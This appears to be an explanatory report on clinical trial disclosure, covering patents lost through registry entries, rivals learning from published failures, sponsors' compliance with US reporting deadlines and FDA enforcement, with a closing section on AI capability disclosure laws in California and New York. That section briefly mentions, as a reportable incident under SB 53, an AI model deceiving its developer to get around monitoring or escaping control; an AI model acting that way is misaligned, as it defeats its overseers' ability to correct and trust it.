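Companies warned that early disclosure would harm them in four ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Companies have lost some patents because of registry entries. Rivals learn from one another's results, mostly about which drugs to abandon, and some may now wait for those results before they invest. There is much less evidence that rivals copied research plans from registries, or that investors punished companies for missing published dates. Hardly any studies measure the disclosing company's losses.

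### The missing examples

Companies could not name a case of harm from early disclosure, and both WHO in 2006 and the US health department in 2016 counted this against them. Davina Ghersi, a research fellow at the University of Sydney, made the same point to Humphreys about WHO's consultation.

The companies' failure to give a good example of harm is some evidence that there was none, since they had trade associations, lawyers and a strong motive to find one. But the evidence is weak, partly because copying is hard to detect. A company that finds a rival testing a similar drug in similar patients can't tell whether the rival read its registry entry, heard about the trial at a conference or had the same idea independently. A company that was harmed may also keep quiet, both to avoid helping other competitors and to keep investors from learning that it has lost its lead.

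The evidence is weaker still because officials expected examples of harm from rules that had barely begun or did not yet exist. When WHO made its decision in May 2006, the journal editors' rule was less than a year old, too new for a copied phase 3 trial to have finished. In 2016 the department was considering whether to make companies publish results for unapproved products, which federal law had never required.

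On 22 December 2005, while WHO was still consulting, ClinicalTrials.gov listed a phase 2 trial of the antibiotic rifaximin. The company lost a patent because of that listing, but only when a court ruled in 2022, so nobody could have cited it as an example of such harm in 2006.

### Registry entries as prior art

Prior art can defeat a patent without containing the exact idea if it would have made the idea obvious to a specialist. Salix Pharmaceuticals, which sells rifaximin as Xifaxan, had patented a dosing schedule for treating irritable bowel syndrome with diarrhoea. Norwich Pharmaceuticals wanted to sell a generic version and argued that two earlier publications made the schedule obvious.

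| Document | Each dose | Doses a day | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry, December 2005 | 275, 550 or 1,100 mg | 2 | 550, 1,100 or 2,200 mg |
| Journal article, 2006 | 400 mg | 3 | 1,200 mg |
| Salix's patent | 550 mg | 3 | 1,650 mg |

The registry entry contained no results and did not mention the patented schedule. But the journal article reported that 400 mg three times a day relieved symptoms and that the best dose might be higher. The Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patents, considered the two together in *Salix Pharmaceuticals, Ltd. v. Norwich Pharmaceuticals Inc.* (2024). It reasoned that a specialist who had read both would have moved up to 550 mg, the next dose in the registry entry, and could reasonably have expected it to work.

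The judges hesitated to say that a phase 2 plan in a registry entry could, on its own, make a dose outside that plan obvious. One of the three dissented on this patent and would have sent the case back, because the lower court had not tied its evidence to a daily dose of 1,650 mg.

Salix did keep its patents on another use of rifaximin, the treatment of a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Because of those patents, the court order blocks final approval of Norwich's application until October 2029, but it does not stop a new application that avoids the patented use.

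This was almost exactly the problem BIO had predicted in 2005. Holman (2024) reports that drug companies see challengers using compulsory trial disclosures against their patents more often, and fear that this will discourage investment. Several companies filed briefs supporting Salix. Patent examiners can also cite registry entries when they first consider an application, according to Morrison Foerster's *Federal court invalidates dosing patent based on clinical trials disclosure*.

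American law generally gives inventors a year to apply for a patent after they publish an idea themselves. Salix applied at least 20 months after the registry entry appeared, so this grace period did not help. A company can protect itself by applying within the year, but its phase 2 trial may not have shown by then which dose works best.

European law has no general grace period of this kind, and the European Patent Office (EPO) has often treated a published trial plan as strong evidence against a patent. Kilburn & Strode's *EPO patentability and clinical trials, episode 2* explains that the EPO's default position is that a public protocol would lead a specialist to reasonably expect the treatment to succeed, even without any results, unless earlier research suggested otherwise. The EPO reasons that ethics and cost both require researchers to be reasonably certain of a benefit before they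 start a trial. The ethical standards that protect participants therefore also make it harder for the sponsor to claim that the treatment's success was surprising.

Just Patent Law's *T 0096/20* (2021) describes a case in which one of the EPO's boards of appeal took this view of detailed protocols. Another board applied similar reasoning to a published proposal for a pancreatic cancer trial combining a peptide vaccine with the chemotherapy drug gemcitabine. According to Just Patent Law (2024), the board found nothing in earlier research that would have discouraged a specialist from trying the combination, and it rejected the patent claim.

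Other boards have been more lenient. According to the law firm CMS, one found that a phase 3 protocol did not by itself create an expectation of success. In a 2025 case about cabazitaxel, a prostate cancer drug, opponents argued that nobody would have authorised a phase 3 trial unless earlier trials had gone well (McKellar, 2025). Kangxin's *EPO pharma case law trends 2025* reports that the board was not convinced. A company therefore can't be sure in advance whether a registry entry will stop it from getting or keeping a European patent.

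These cases show that early disclosure has harmed some companies, but the damage is narrower than companies suggested in 2005. It mostly affects later patents on new doses, uses and combinations, rather than the original patent on the molecule. It comes from the description of a trial at its start, so delaying publication of the results would not prevent it. In Salix's case, the winner was a generic manufacturer that wanted to sell the same drug more cheaply, and no rival had used the entry to overtake Salix's research.

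### Learning from rivals' failures

Companies also feared that rivals would learn from results they had not paid for, and rivals clearly do. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed 10,639 phase 2 projects between 1997 and 2014, counting a drug once for each disease it was meant to treat. It tested whether a company became more likely to drop a project in the six months after a rival dropped a related one. It compared projects of the same age, in the same disease area and at the same time, with and without such news.

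Whether early disclosure helped a competitor depended on how similar its drug was to the one that failed. In the table, the maker of XB-12, a hypothetical breast cancer drug, learns of three different failures.

| What the rival dropped | Example | Change in the chance of dropping one's own project |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological target | A breast cancer drug that blocks the same protein as XB-12 | Up 109% |
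| Different disease, same target | A lung cancer drug that blocks that protein | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different target | A breast cancer drug that works in another way | No significant change |

On average, companies dropped 1.2% of their projects each quarter, so a 109% increase raises the rate to about 2.5%. Most companies carried on even after very discouraging news. Failures in phase 2 did not change how often companies dropped projects that had already reached phase 3.

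Two companies testing similar drugs might independently discover the same problem at about the same time. Krieger checked for this by looking only at projects too young to have finished their first phase 2 trial, and the effect was about the same size.

Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have abandoned 129 fewer projects, out of 2,550, and would have taken longer to abandon many others. That would have added 1,683 quarters of phase 2 testing, costing more than $2 billion. The figure is rough because it assumes that companies would have started the same projects even if they had expected to learn nothing from rivals. Companies learned from announcements that rivals had ended projects, and most of these announcements were made without any legal duty to publish full results. The study therefore shows that companies use such information when they get it, but not how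 much the disclosure rules added to it.

In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of the 2007 law using 24,608 yearly observations of company drug projects from 2002 to 2012. After the law, companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a project and started fewer new ones. Because other things changed in those years, including the financial crisis, the study also compared diseases. The law should have revealed most in diseases where companies ran most of the trials, because academic researchers had already begun to disclose more about their trials from 2004 under the journal editors' rule. Suspensions did rise more in those diseases.

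Before the law, a company was less likely to suspend a project after its rivals had suspended theirs, presumably because it faced less competition. Companies became more likely to follow their rivals after the law, which seems to have let them see why a rival's drug had failed. The effect was larger for companies that were short of money.

Hsu and colleagues describe the law as requiring results from both successful and failed trials, but until 2017 it did not require them for drugs that never won approval, which account for a large share of failures. If the law did cause the extra suspensions, companies must have learned from something else, such as fuller registry entries, results that rivals chose to publish, or failed trials of drugs already on the market.

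### Who gained and who lost

The $2 billion in Krieger's estimate is money that rivals avoided spending on drugs that would probably have failed, not money that the disclosing companies lost. A company whose drug has failed has already lost its investment, and a rival avoiding the same mistake does not directly add to that loss. The company may lose some advantage indirectly, because the rival can move its money to a better project sooner. But if the company has another drug for the same disease, it benefits when the rival gives up.

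Successful results are more sensitive, since they can encourage a rival to continue developing a similar drug. Hsu and colleagues argue that the benefit to rivals is limited, because the FDA usually gives the maker of a new drug at least five years of exclusive rights after approval.

Patients can also gain, because fewer people take a failing drug in trials when the company abandons it early. Hsu and colleagues also found fewer serious adverse events linked to the drugs of companies most affected by the law. But some of the projects that companies dropped or never started might have worked. The researchers estimate the health lost where drug development slowed at about 8.3% of the disease burden, and the health gained from safer drugs at about 8.8%. These figures come from comparisons between broad groups of diseases, whose burden depends on much more than new drugs, so they can't show whether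 patients gained overall.

### Waiting for rivals' results

If companies can learn from each other's trials, each has a reason to let the others go first. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, set out this problem in a simple model of two companies with similar drugs. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that each trial costs $40 million and has a 50% chance of success, and that success is worth $100 million. A company that starts now expects to make

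0.5 × $100 million − $40 million = $10 million

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the two drugs share the same fate, and a 20% chance that their outcomes are independent. If the other company goes first and succeeds, the second company's chance of success rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, and its expected profit rises to $50 million. If the first company fails, the second company's chance falls to 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, and it saves its money. A company that waits for the published result therefore expects

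0.5 × $50 million + 0.5 × $0 = $25 million

Waiting a year for the first company to disclose its result is worth $22.5 million to the second company, if the delay reduces the value by a tenth. If the result stays secret, waiting only reduces the original $10 million to $9 million, so the second company may as well start immediately.

In this example, the first company still expects $10 million after publication, provided that the market is large enough for both drugs. But both companies would rather be second. If both wait, neither learns anything and patients wait longer for a treatment. In the model, full disclosure is therefore not always best for society, even though it prevents wasted trials.

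Cunningham and colleagues then looked for such delays by comparing company trials before and after the 2017 rule took effect.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trials with results public within two years of completion | 68% | 78% |
| The same, unsuccessful trials only | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial of the same drug within a year | Almost 70% | Under 50% |
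| Hospitals and other sites active two years into a phase 2 cancer trial | About 8 | Fewer than 4 |

The number of sites may have fallen less than the last row suggests. When the study compared cancer trials of the same age and adjusted for other differences, trials begun after the rule had only one or two fewer sites than those begun before it.

A comparison of two periods can't show on its own that the rule caused the slowdown. Trials may have become more complicated or more expensive, and new international standards for running them arrived at about the same time. Development had also begun to slow a little before 2017, although companies had known about the proposed rule since 2014. The pandemic is a poor explanation because the drop was already sharp among trials that began in 2017.

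Two further findings make the waiting explanation more plausible. Universities and other non-commercial sponsors published far more results after the rule, but their trials slowed much less, if at all. These sponsors had the same new paperwork as companies but less reason to watch competitors. After the rule, cancer trials were also slower to finish when many trials of related drugs had finished but not yet published results. When the number of these unpublished trials was about 2.7 times higher, the chance that a cancer trial would finish in a given month was about 0.6 percentage points lower than it would have been before the rule. The average chance was 1.8%.

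Companies may also have slowed down to protect their own results. A sponsor that takes longer to collect its main data pushes back its reporting deadline, so it can publish later without breaking any rule. The study can't fully separate this motive from the wish to learn from others.

Companies warned that rivals would use their information to move faster. If the slowdown is real, rivals are instead using it to justify moving more slowly, and the main losers would be patients who wait longer for drugs that work.

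### Copying a research plan

In 2005, companies most often said they feared that a rival would read a registry entry and copy the whole programme. No study seems to have traced a copied trial to a registry entry. The nearest evidence is about how companies respond to each other's successes.

Cunningham and colleagues found that companies were more likely to start a phase 2 trial after other companies' drugs had succeeded with the same mechanism. When the number of such successes rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the monthly chance of starting a trial rose by 1.65 percentage points, from an average of about 1%. By contrast, companies were less likely to start a trial after a drug for a similar disease succeeded, presumably because that meant stronger competition.

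The companies seem to have been following a promising direction, but they were responding to results rather than plans, and they were pressing ahead with drugs they already had. A company that copied a plan would have to act before anyone knew whether the plan was any good. Most phase 2 drugs fail, so it would usually be copying a drug that went on to fail.

In a separate study, Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2025) examined a longer process by linking drug candidates to chemically similar drugs that came later. They found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful successors. The original developer does not necessarily share in that success, so companies may have too little reason to try new ideas. The finding does not show that registries made imitation easier, because other researchers can also learn about a new molecule from patents, scientific articles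 and conferences.

Companies may have learned little from registries because they were already watching each other. Krieger notes that tracking rivals' projects has become a profitable business. Hsu and colleagues think that developers may have known about all the relevant projects in their field even before the 2007 law, although they lacked details of trial designs and outcomes. If they are right, a registry entry could still have revealed a rival's dose or primary outcome, but seldom the existence of its programme. The fall in new projects after 2007 also counts against the idea that disclosure led to widespread copying, although a few companies could still have copied rivals.

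### Secrecy and investors

Companies behave as though disclosure harms them. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) found that companies in more competitive markets were less likely to publish trial results. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the study covered more than 147,000 phase 2 and 3 trials run by companies and public bodies between 2007 and 2019. A later version, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (2025), found that a company became less likely to report its results after a competitor's drug won approval.

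Kao's explanation is that companies in competitive markets want to keep useful knowledge from their rivals. Companies may also want to hide disappointing results because, once a competing drug is on sale, those results may persuade doctors to prescribe it instead. Disclosure rules are meant to bring out such results.

Aghamolla and Thakor (2021), in *Do mandatory disclosure requirements for private firms increase the propensity of going public?*, found signs that drug companies value secrecy in a different decision, whether to go public. A company that sells shares to the public has to reveal much more about itself than a private one does. If some drug companies stayed private to protect their secrets, a law that forced them to disclose their trials anyway would remove part of their reason for staying private.

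The study followed 1,264 private drug companies from 2004 to 2009. Because the 2007 law exempted phase 1 trials, companies with more of their projects in later phases were more exposed to it. Among the most exposed tenth, the average chance of going public rose from 2.5% to 4.6% after the law, while among the least exposed tenth it stayed at 1.6%. The increase was concentrated among companies that had disclosed little before the law and those that faced many competitors, as one would expect if secrecy had been valuable to them.

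Only 53 of the companies went public, so a few different decisions could have changed the result substantially. Aghamolla and Thakor found a similar pattern in Germany, where a 2006 reform forced private companies in all industries to publish their accounts. Both findings suggest that companies gave up something they valued, but do not show how much it was worth or whether any rival used it.

Companies also worried that investors would punish them for delays, because a registry shows when a sponsor expects to finish a trial and anyone can see when that date slips. There seems to be no direct study of how share prices respond to missed registry dates. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the 2007 law narrowed the gap between what companies and outsiders knew, and made forecasts more accurate. Better information could hurt a company that is running late and help one that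 is on schedule.

The slower trials after 2017 suggest that investors' reactions to delay were not strong enough to speed companies up, though companies may simply have announced later dates from the start. Aghamolla and Thakor found that companies which went public because of the 2007 law later started fewer drugs of their own, suspended more projects and bought safer ones from others. They think managers feared that shareholders would blame them for failures caused by bad luck. That pressure came from having public shareholders, so a private company with a late trial would not have felt it.

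## How far sponsors met the deadlines

In the United States, companies have generally obeyed the disclosure rules better than universities have. If early disclosure harmed companies as much as they feared, they should have been the sponsors most inclined to break the rules. Companies and universities both registered most trials on time, but by early 2021 they had reported fewer than 40% of results on time, and almost a third of the results due were still missing.

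A sponsor can fail to disclose by filing an entry with almost no information, filing late or never filing. Journal editors could refuse to publish a trial with a poor entry or none, and in 2005 this threat changed sponsors' behaviour within months. The FDA can fine sponsors for late and missing entries, but it had not fined anyone by July 2026.

### Entries that named no drug

Zarin and colleagues compared the contents of ClinicalTrials.gov on 20 May and 11 October 2005, before and after the journal editors' 13 September deadline for registering trials already under way. The registry grew by 73% between those dates, mostly in the weeks around the deadline.

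The study also checked whether companies' entries for drug and vaccine trials named the treatment specifically. It searched the treatment-name field for vague phrases such as "investigational drug", and counted a company's own serial number as a specific name. Only four companies had used the vague phrases.

| Company | Vague entries, May 2005 | Vague entries, October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | 120 of 132 | 1 of 184 |
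| GlaxoSmithKline | 53 of 104 | 48 of 232 |
| Pfizer | 22 of 75 | 32 of 299 |
| Eli Lilly | 3 of 96 | 3 of 232 |
| All other companies | 0 of 1,619 | 0 of 3,468 |

Merck corrected 119 old entries, giving a drug name in 94 and a serial number in 25. These corrections account for the entire net fall in vague entries, from 198 to 84. GSK corrected only six of its 53, and Pfizer added more vague entries than it corrected. The true numbers of vague entries were probably higher, because the search did not catch descriptions such as "antibiotic".

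The 1997 law did not specify how informative this field had to be, so the registry's staff could not insist on a drug's name.

Companies were less forthcoming about the primary outcome. They left it blank in the entries for 637 of the 2,670 treatment trials they added between May and October, or 24%. The editors had asked for this item, but ClinicalTrials.gov accepted entries without it. Novartis left it blank in 231 of its 239 new entries, more than a third of the blanks, while Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224. These companies faced similar competition, so the difference probably reflects company policy more than the value of the information.

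Zarin and colleagues' figures give only limited support to their suggestion that commercial worries might explain some of the variation. Companies omitted the outcome more often in phase 4 trials (35%), which study drugs already on sale, than in phases 1 to 3 (21% to 24%), when they had more commercial information to protect.

Some sponsors filled in the primary outcome field too vaguely for it to be of much use. The study graded 657 primary outcomes from the ten largest companies. Only 31% included both a specific measure and a time, and 17% were as vague as "clinical response" or "tolerability". A sponsor that registers "clinical response" can later choose almost any measure of improvement and say it kept to its plan.

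Many trial registrations were still vague or incomplete in 2012. Viergever, Karam and colleagues (2014), in *The Quality of Registration of Clinical Trials*, examined 386 trials registered that year, drawn at random from registries around the world. They found that 57.6% of the primary outcomes were specific and had a meaningful time frame, up from 38.2% in a similar sample from 2008 and 2009. Only about half of the drug treatments were fully described, with name, dose, duration, frequency and route.

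### Why refusing to publish worked

The editors' threat worked partly because it was easy to carry out. Researchers brought their trials to the editors by submitting articles, so the editors did not have to search for unregistered ones. An editor could look up a trial's registry entry and compare its date with the start of enrolment. Registering late did not avoid the penalty, which was losing the chance to publish in the editors' journals, something most researchers badly wanted.

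The registrations of 2005 fit this explanation. Universities, foundations and similar sponsors went from 273 treatment trials on ClinicalTrials.gov in May to 4,825 in October. They conducted about half of the newly registered trials outside the United States, where the 1997 law generally did not apply. The law applied only to trials that used an FDA permit for testing an investigational drug, and 45% of the trials that companies added between May and October did not use one.

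The recent scandals over Paxil and Merck's painkiller Vioxx may also have encouraged sponsors to register, as may the bills Congress was considering to make registration compulsory. But neither would explain why so many sponsors registered in the weeks around 13 September.

The editors could not pressure sponsors that did not want to publish, which was a serious gap because unpublished trials were the main reason for having a registry. The editors' rule also did not end late registration. Viergever and colleagues found that 47.9% of the 2012 trials registered after the month in which they enrolled their first participant, compared with 53.4% for 2008 and 2009, a difference small enough to be chance. Half of the late trials were at least eight months late. The researchers who registered late may not have planned to publish in a journal that applied the rule, or may have expected its editors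 to overlook the date.

### Late and missing entries

US law also set deadlines for registering trials and reporting results. In *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, DeVito and Goldacre measured how well sponsors met them. They downloaded all of ClinicalTrials.gov on 18 January 2021, four years after the Final Rule took effect, and identified 27,645 trials that the rule covered.

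Sponsors registered 88.4% of these trials within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The other 3,216 were late by a median of 111 days, and about a quarter were late by almost a year or more. By then, the researchers in a short trial might already know how it was turning out.

The true rate of timely registration was probably lower, because the study could include only trials listed on ClinicalTrials.gov and so missed those that sponsors never registered.

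Sponsors did much worse at reporting results. By January 2021, results were due for 8,863 trials. Sponsors had reported results for 3,499 (39.5%) within the one-year deadline and for another 2,600 late, a total of 68.8%. The remaining 2,764 trials had no reported results. Some of these results had only recently become due, so sponsors may have reported them soon afterwards.

The difference may arise partly because many journals require a registry entry for publication but do not require sponsors to post results. Registration also comes when the research team is complete and funded, but by the time results are due, the team may have moved on to other work.

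Sponsors could also lawfully postpone the deadline, but few did. DeVito and Goldacre's analysis of delay requests covered 1,354 trials, compared with 8,863 whose results had already fallen due. Industry sponsored 89% of the 1,354, as expected, since the option was designed mainly for products seeking approval.

Sponsors made 66.0% of these requests before the results were due and the rest a median of 72 days late. A company carefully guarding a secret would be unlikely to miss that deadline.

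### Where reporting stood in 2026

In April 2026, the FDA reported that its internal analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the studies that were past their deadline and very likely covered by the law. The share in DeVito and Goldacre's study was 31.2%, so reporting seems to have improved little in five years.

The two figures are only roughly comparable. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the FDA did not say which years it had examined or how many of the studies tested devices rather than drugs. The FDA also did not say how many sponsors had reported late, so its figure cannot replace the 39.5% figure for results reported on time.

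Results can be slow to appear even when a drug succeeds. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. On average, results were posted publicly more than a year after a study ended. This delay does not show that the sponsors broke the law, since many could have certified a delay while they sought approval.

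### Companies, universities and secrecy

When the FDA announced its figures, its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" and said they had a duty to publish whatever the effect on their share price. But companies were not the worst offenders in 2021. The figures below for non-commercial sponsors are DeVito and Goldacre's totals minus the companies' trials.

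| Requirement met on time | Companies | Universities and other non-commercial sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | 91.9% of 11,444 trials | 85.9% of 16,201 trials |
| Results | 45.2% of 3,951 trials | 34.9% of 4,912 trials |
| Request for delay | 67.6% of 1,204 trials | 52.7% of 150 trials |

Non-commercial sponsors were responsible for about 60% of the results that missed the deadline. They rarely have a product to protect from competitors, so commercial secrecy cannot explain most of the late and missing results.

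A sponsor's experience mattered more than whether it was a company. Sponsors with no more than 11 trials on the registry reported 19.4% of their results on time, while those with at least 988 reported 66.5%. Large sponsors have more secrets to protect, but they also have staff who know the rules.

In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, George Tidmarsh, then the director of the FDA's drug centre, cited research in which large companies generally did better at reporting than academic medical centres. He explained that large companies usually have regulatory departments to manage disclosure, while at a university the task may fall to an individual researcher. He therefore encouraged academic centres to manage their reporting centrally.

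Lawyers who work with sponsors also mostly blame disorganisation. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) accept that some sponsors may hide bad results on purpose. In their experience, though, sponsors more often fail to report because staff leave, nobody is clearly responsible for reporting, or the company that ran the trial no longer exists. The lawyers Stephanie Agu and Heidi Gertner told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that sponsors may not know they have to report, or may think only about publishing in a journal. The lawyers' explanation fits the figures for small sponsors and universities, although lawyers have some reason to prefer an innocent explanation for their clients' failures.

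In March 2026, the FDA sent a letter to the Canadian company Duchesnay about its trial of Diclegis, its drug for nausea in pregnancy, in pregnant adolescents. The drug was already on sale. Duchesnay had entered the results in the registry's submission system by June 2022 but never completed the last steps, so the public could not see them. The company probably wasn't trying to hide the results, since it had already entered them.

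Kao found, however, that companies in more competitive markets were less likely to publish, which suggests that competition has some effect. Companies may comply better than universities overall because they have more staff for the work, but still withhold the few results that matter most to them.

Hiding bad news is also a different motive from protecting a trade secret. Cunningham and colleagues report that before the 2017 rule, companies published the results of unsuccessful trials less often than those of other trials. Competitors may learn little they could copy from a failed trial, but it can still alarm investors and doctors. Universities have a similar motive, since researchers may lose interest in a trial that found nothing. Makary's remark about share prices was about bad news, and longer protection from competitors would not remove the motive to hide it.

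### The penalties

The FDA's letter to Duchesnay sets out the usual steps against a sponsor that has not reported:

1. The FDA sends a warning letter called a pre-notice, which asks the sponsor to check its records and submit any missing results. After 30 days the FDA reviews the trial again.
2. If it finds a violation, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance. The NIH must then mark the trial's public entry to show that the sponsor broke the rules.
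3. The FDA can seek a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. If the sponsor still has not corrected the violation 30 days after the formal notice, the FDA can seek up to $10,000 more for each further day.

The government adjusts these amounts for inflation. At the original rate, a sponsor that left a violation uncorrected for a year after the 30 days ran out could owe about $3.65 million. That would be a lot of money for a small company or a university researcher, but not for a company that spends $100 million on one drug's final trials.

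The large fines are daily penalties, which start only 30 days after the FDA issues a formal notice. A sponsor that never receives a notice can be years late without owing any daily fines.

McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* says the government can also withhold federal grants, seek court injunctions and bring criminal prosecutions. It also notes that when companies apply to sell a product, they must certify that they have met the registry's requirements. This resembles the journal editors' rule because it applies when the company needs something from the regulator. But it does not affect a company that has abandoned its drug, or a university that never applies for approval.

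### Seife v. HHS

The FDA issued no notices of noncompliance for more than 12 years after the 2007 law. In December 2018, two critics sued the Department of Health and Human Services and its agencies to try to change this. They were Charles Seife, an investigative journalist, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who leads the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group. Xconomy's *Court Rules More Trial Data Must Be Posted On* reports that Seife had been trying to get information about a trial of eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy.

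Their first claim concerned the Final Rule's exemption for older trials of products that were still unapproved when the trial ended. The exemption let a company that finished a trial in 2012 and won approval in 2015 keep the results off the registry permanently.

Judge Naomi Buchwald rejected this exemption in February 2020, holding that the department's interpretation "is unlawful and must be set aside" (CSPI, *Transparency advocates win victory for public access to clinical trial data*). Wicks and Clissold (2020), in *Court Determines that Decade's Worth of Missing Data Must Be Published*, explain that the decision depended on the word "is" in the law's requirement to report results for each covered trial of a drug "that is approved". Buchwald took this to mean any drug that is approved now, even if it was not approved when the trial ended. The department argued that this reading would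 impose a duty retroactively, but Buchwald replied that sponsors had known about the requirement since 2007.

Seife and Lurie also asked the court to make the agencies enforce the law, but they lost on this claim. Buchwald held that the FDA has to issue a notice only after it determines that a sponsor has broken the rules, and that it may choose whether to make such a determination. Since it had never made one, it had no duty to send notices. The NIH did not have to mark any entries, because there were no notices to record.

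The ruling therefore increased the number of results that sponsors owed without requiring anyone to collect them. Wicks and Clissold noted at the time that it was unclear whether the FDA would require sponsors to submit the old results, or how long they would have. The ruling also did not cover trials that sponsors completed before 2017 for drugs that were never approved, although sponsors are least likely to publish those results voluntarily.

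### Enforcement since 2021

The FDA sent its first notice of noncompliance to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021. RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that the company had completed the trial at issue in June 2017 and had ignored a pre-notice in July 2020.

By July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed eight notices. Five had gone to companies, two to individual doctors and one to a foundation. None of the companies was among the largest drug makers, and the page listed no fines.

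The FDA relies much more on pre-notices, which seem to work well. *Analyzing delays and enforcement challenges in FDA clinical trial reporting oversight*, by the access-to-medicines campaign group UAEM, found that 57 pre-notices between 2013 and 2021 led to more than 90% compliance. The FDA chose which sponsors to warn, so others might not respond as readily. Still, sending a letter takes little effort, and a sponsor that forgot to report has no reason to resist.

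The FDA has sent very few pre-notices, so sponsors have had little reason to fear a fine. It issued 58 from 2013 to April 2021 and about 174 in the next five years, or roughly 35 a year. At that rate, it would need almost 80 years to write to the sponsors of the 2,764 trials that had no results in January 2021.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried a less formal approach on a much larger scale. It sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded. These trials seemed to have no results, or had results that had not passed the registry's quality checks. The FDA asked for voluntary compliance before it considered further action. It has not published figures on how many sponsors then reported.

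The agency has since issued at least two more formal notices. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported on 25 November that Duchesnay and Addex Pharma had received them in October. Duchesnay's notice came about seven months after its pre-notice and more than four years after the company entered its results without submitting them.

Sponsors do better with studies that the FDA has specifically requested. When it approves a drug, the FDA often asks for further research on safety or effectiveness. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes research from July 2026 in which sponsors had completed the requested studies for nearly nine out of ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results. The FDA knows from the start which studies it requested and which company owes them, whereas for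 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov it first has to work out whether the law covers a trial and who is responsible for reporting it.

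## When AI developers must disclose capabilities

Most AI disclosure rules apply when a developer releases a model. Developers must file some information earlier, but it either stays with a regulator or reveals little about what the model can do. California's law has applied since January 2026, similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has separate rules for the most powerful models. None of these laws requires developers to record a test plan before running the test.

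### California's report at release

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must disclose how they handle catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It counts only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

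A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. One framework covers all the developer's frontier models. The developer can change it at any time, but must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

The main disclosure about a particular model is the transparency report, which the developer must publish before or when it deploys the model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company can therefore let outside testers study a model for months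 before its report is due.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law sets no deadline for the assessment itself, so staff can start using a model before the developer has assessed it. The developer's framework must explain how it reviews these risks when it decides to use a model extensively internally.

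Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if someone is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A test showing that a model could help to build a weapon doesn't trigger the 15-day deadline.

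Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is not an escrow system, because developers do not have to file the unredacted text with the state.

The internal-use summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and SB 53 sets no date for releasing them. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, but the report does not have to include the internal-use summaries. The public therefore has no official record of whether developers sent their first summaries on time.

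The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as large. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

### Faster incident reports in New York and an audit in Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of SB 53, including its compute and revenue thresholds, the report required at deployment and the grounds for redaction.

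New York allows much less time for incident reports. A developer has 72 hours after it decides that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Internal-use summaries are due every three months unless the state agrees to a different schedule. The office that receives these summaries may share them with other government bodies and adopt rules that require further reporting.

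The RAISE Act also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement. This requirement is the closest American counterpart to registration before a trial, but the statement describes only the company. The developer lists its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and renews the statement at least every two years. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Readers will learn from it that a company works on frontier models, but not which model the company is training or what it expects the model to do.

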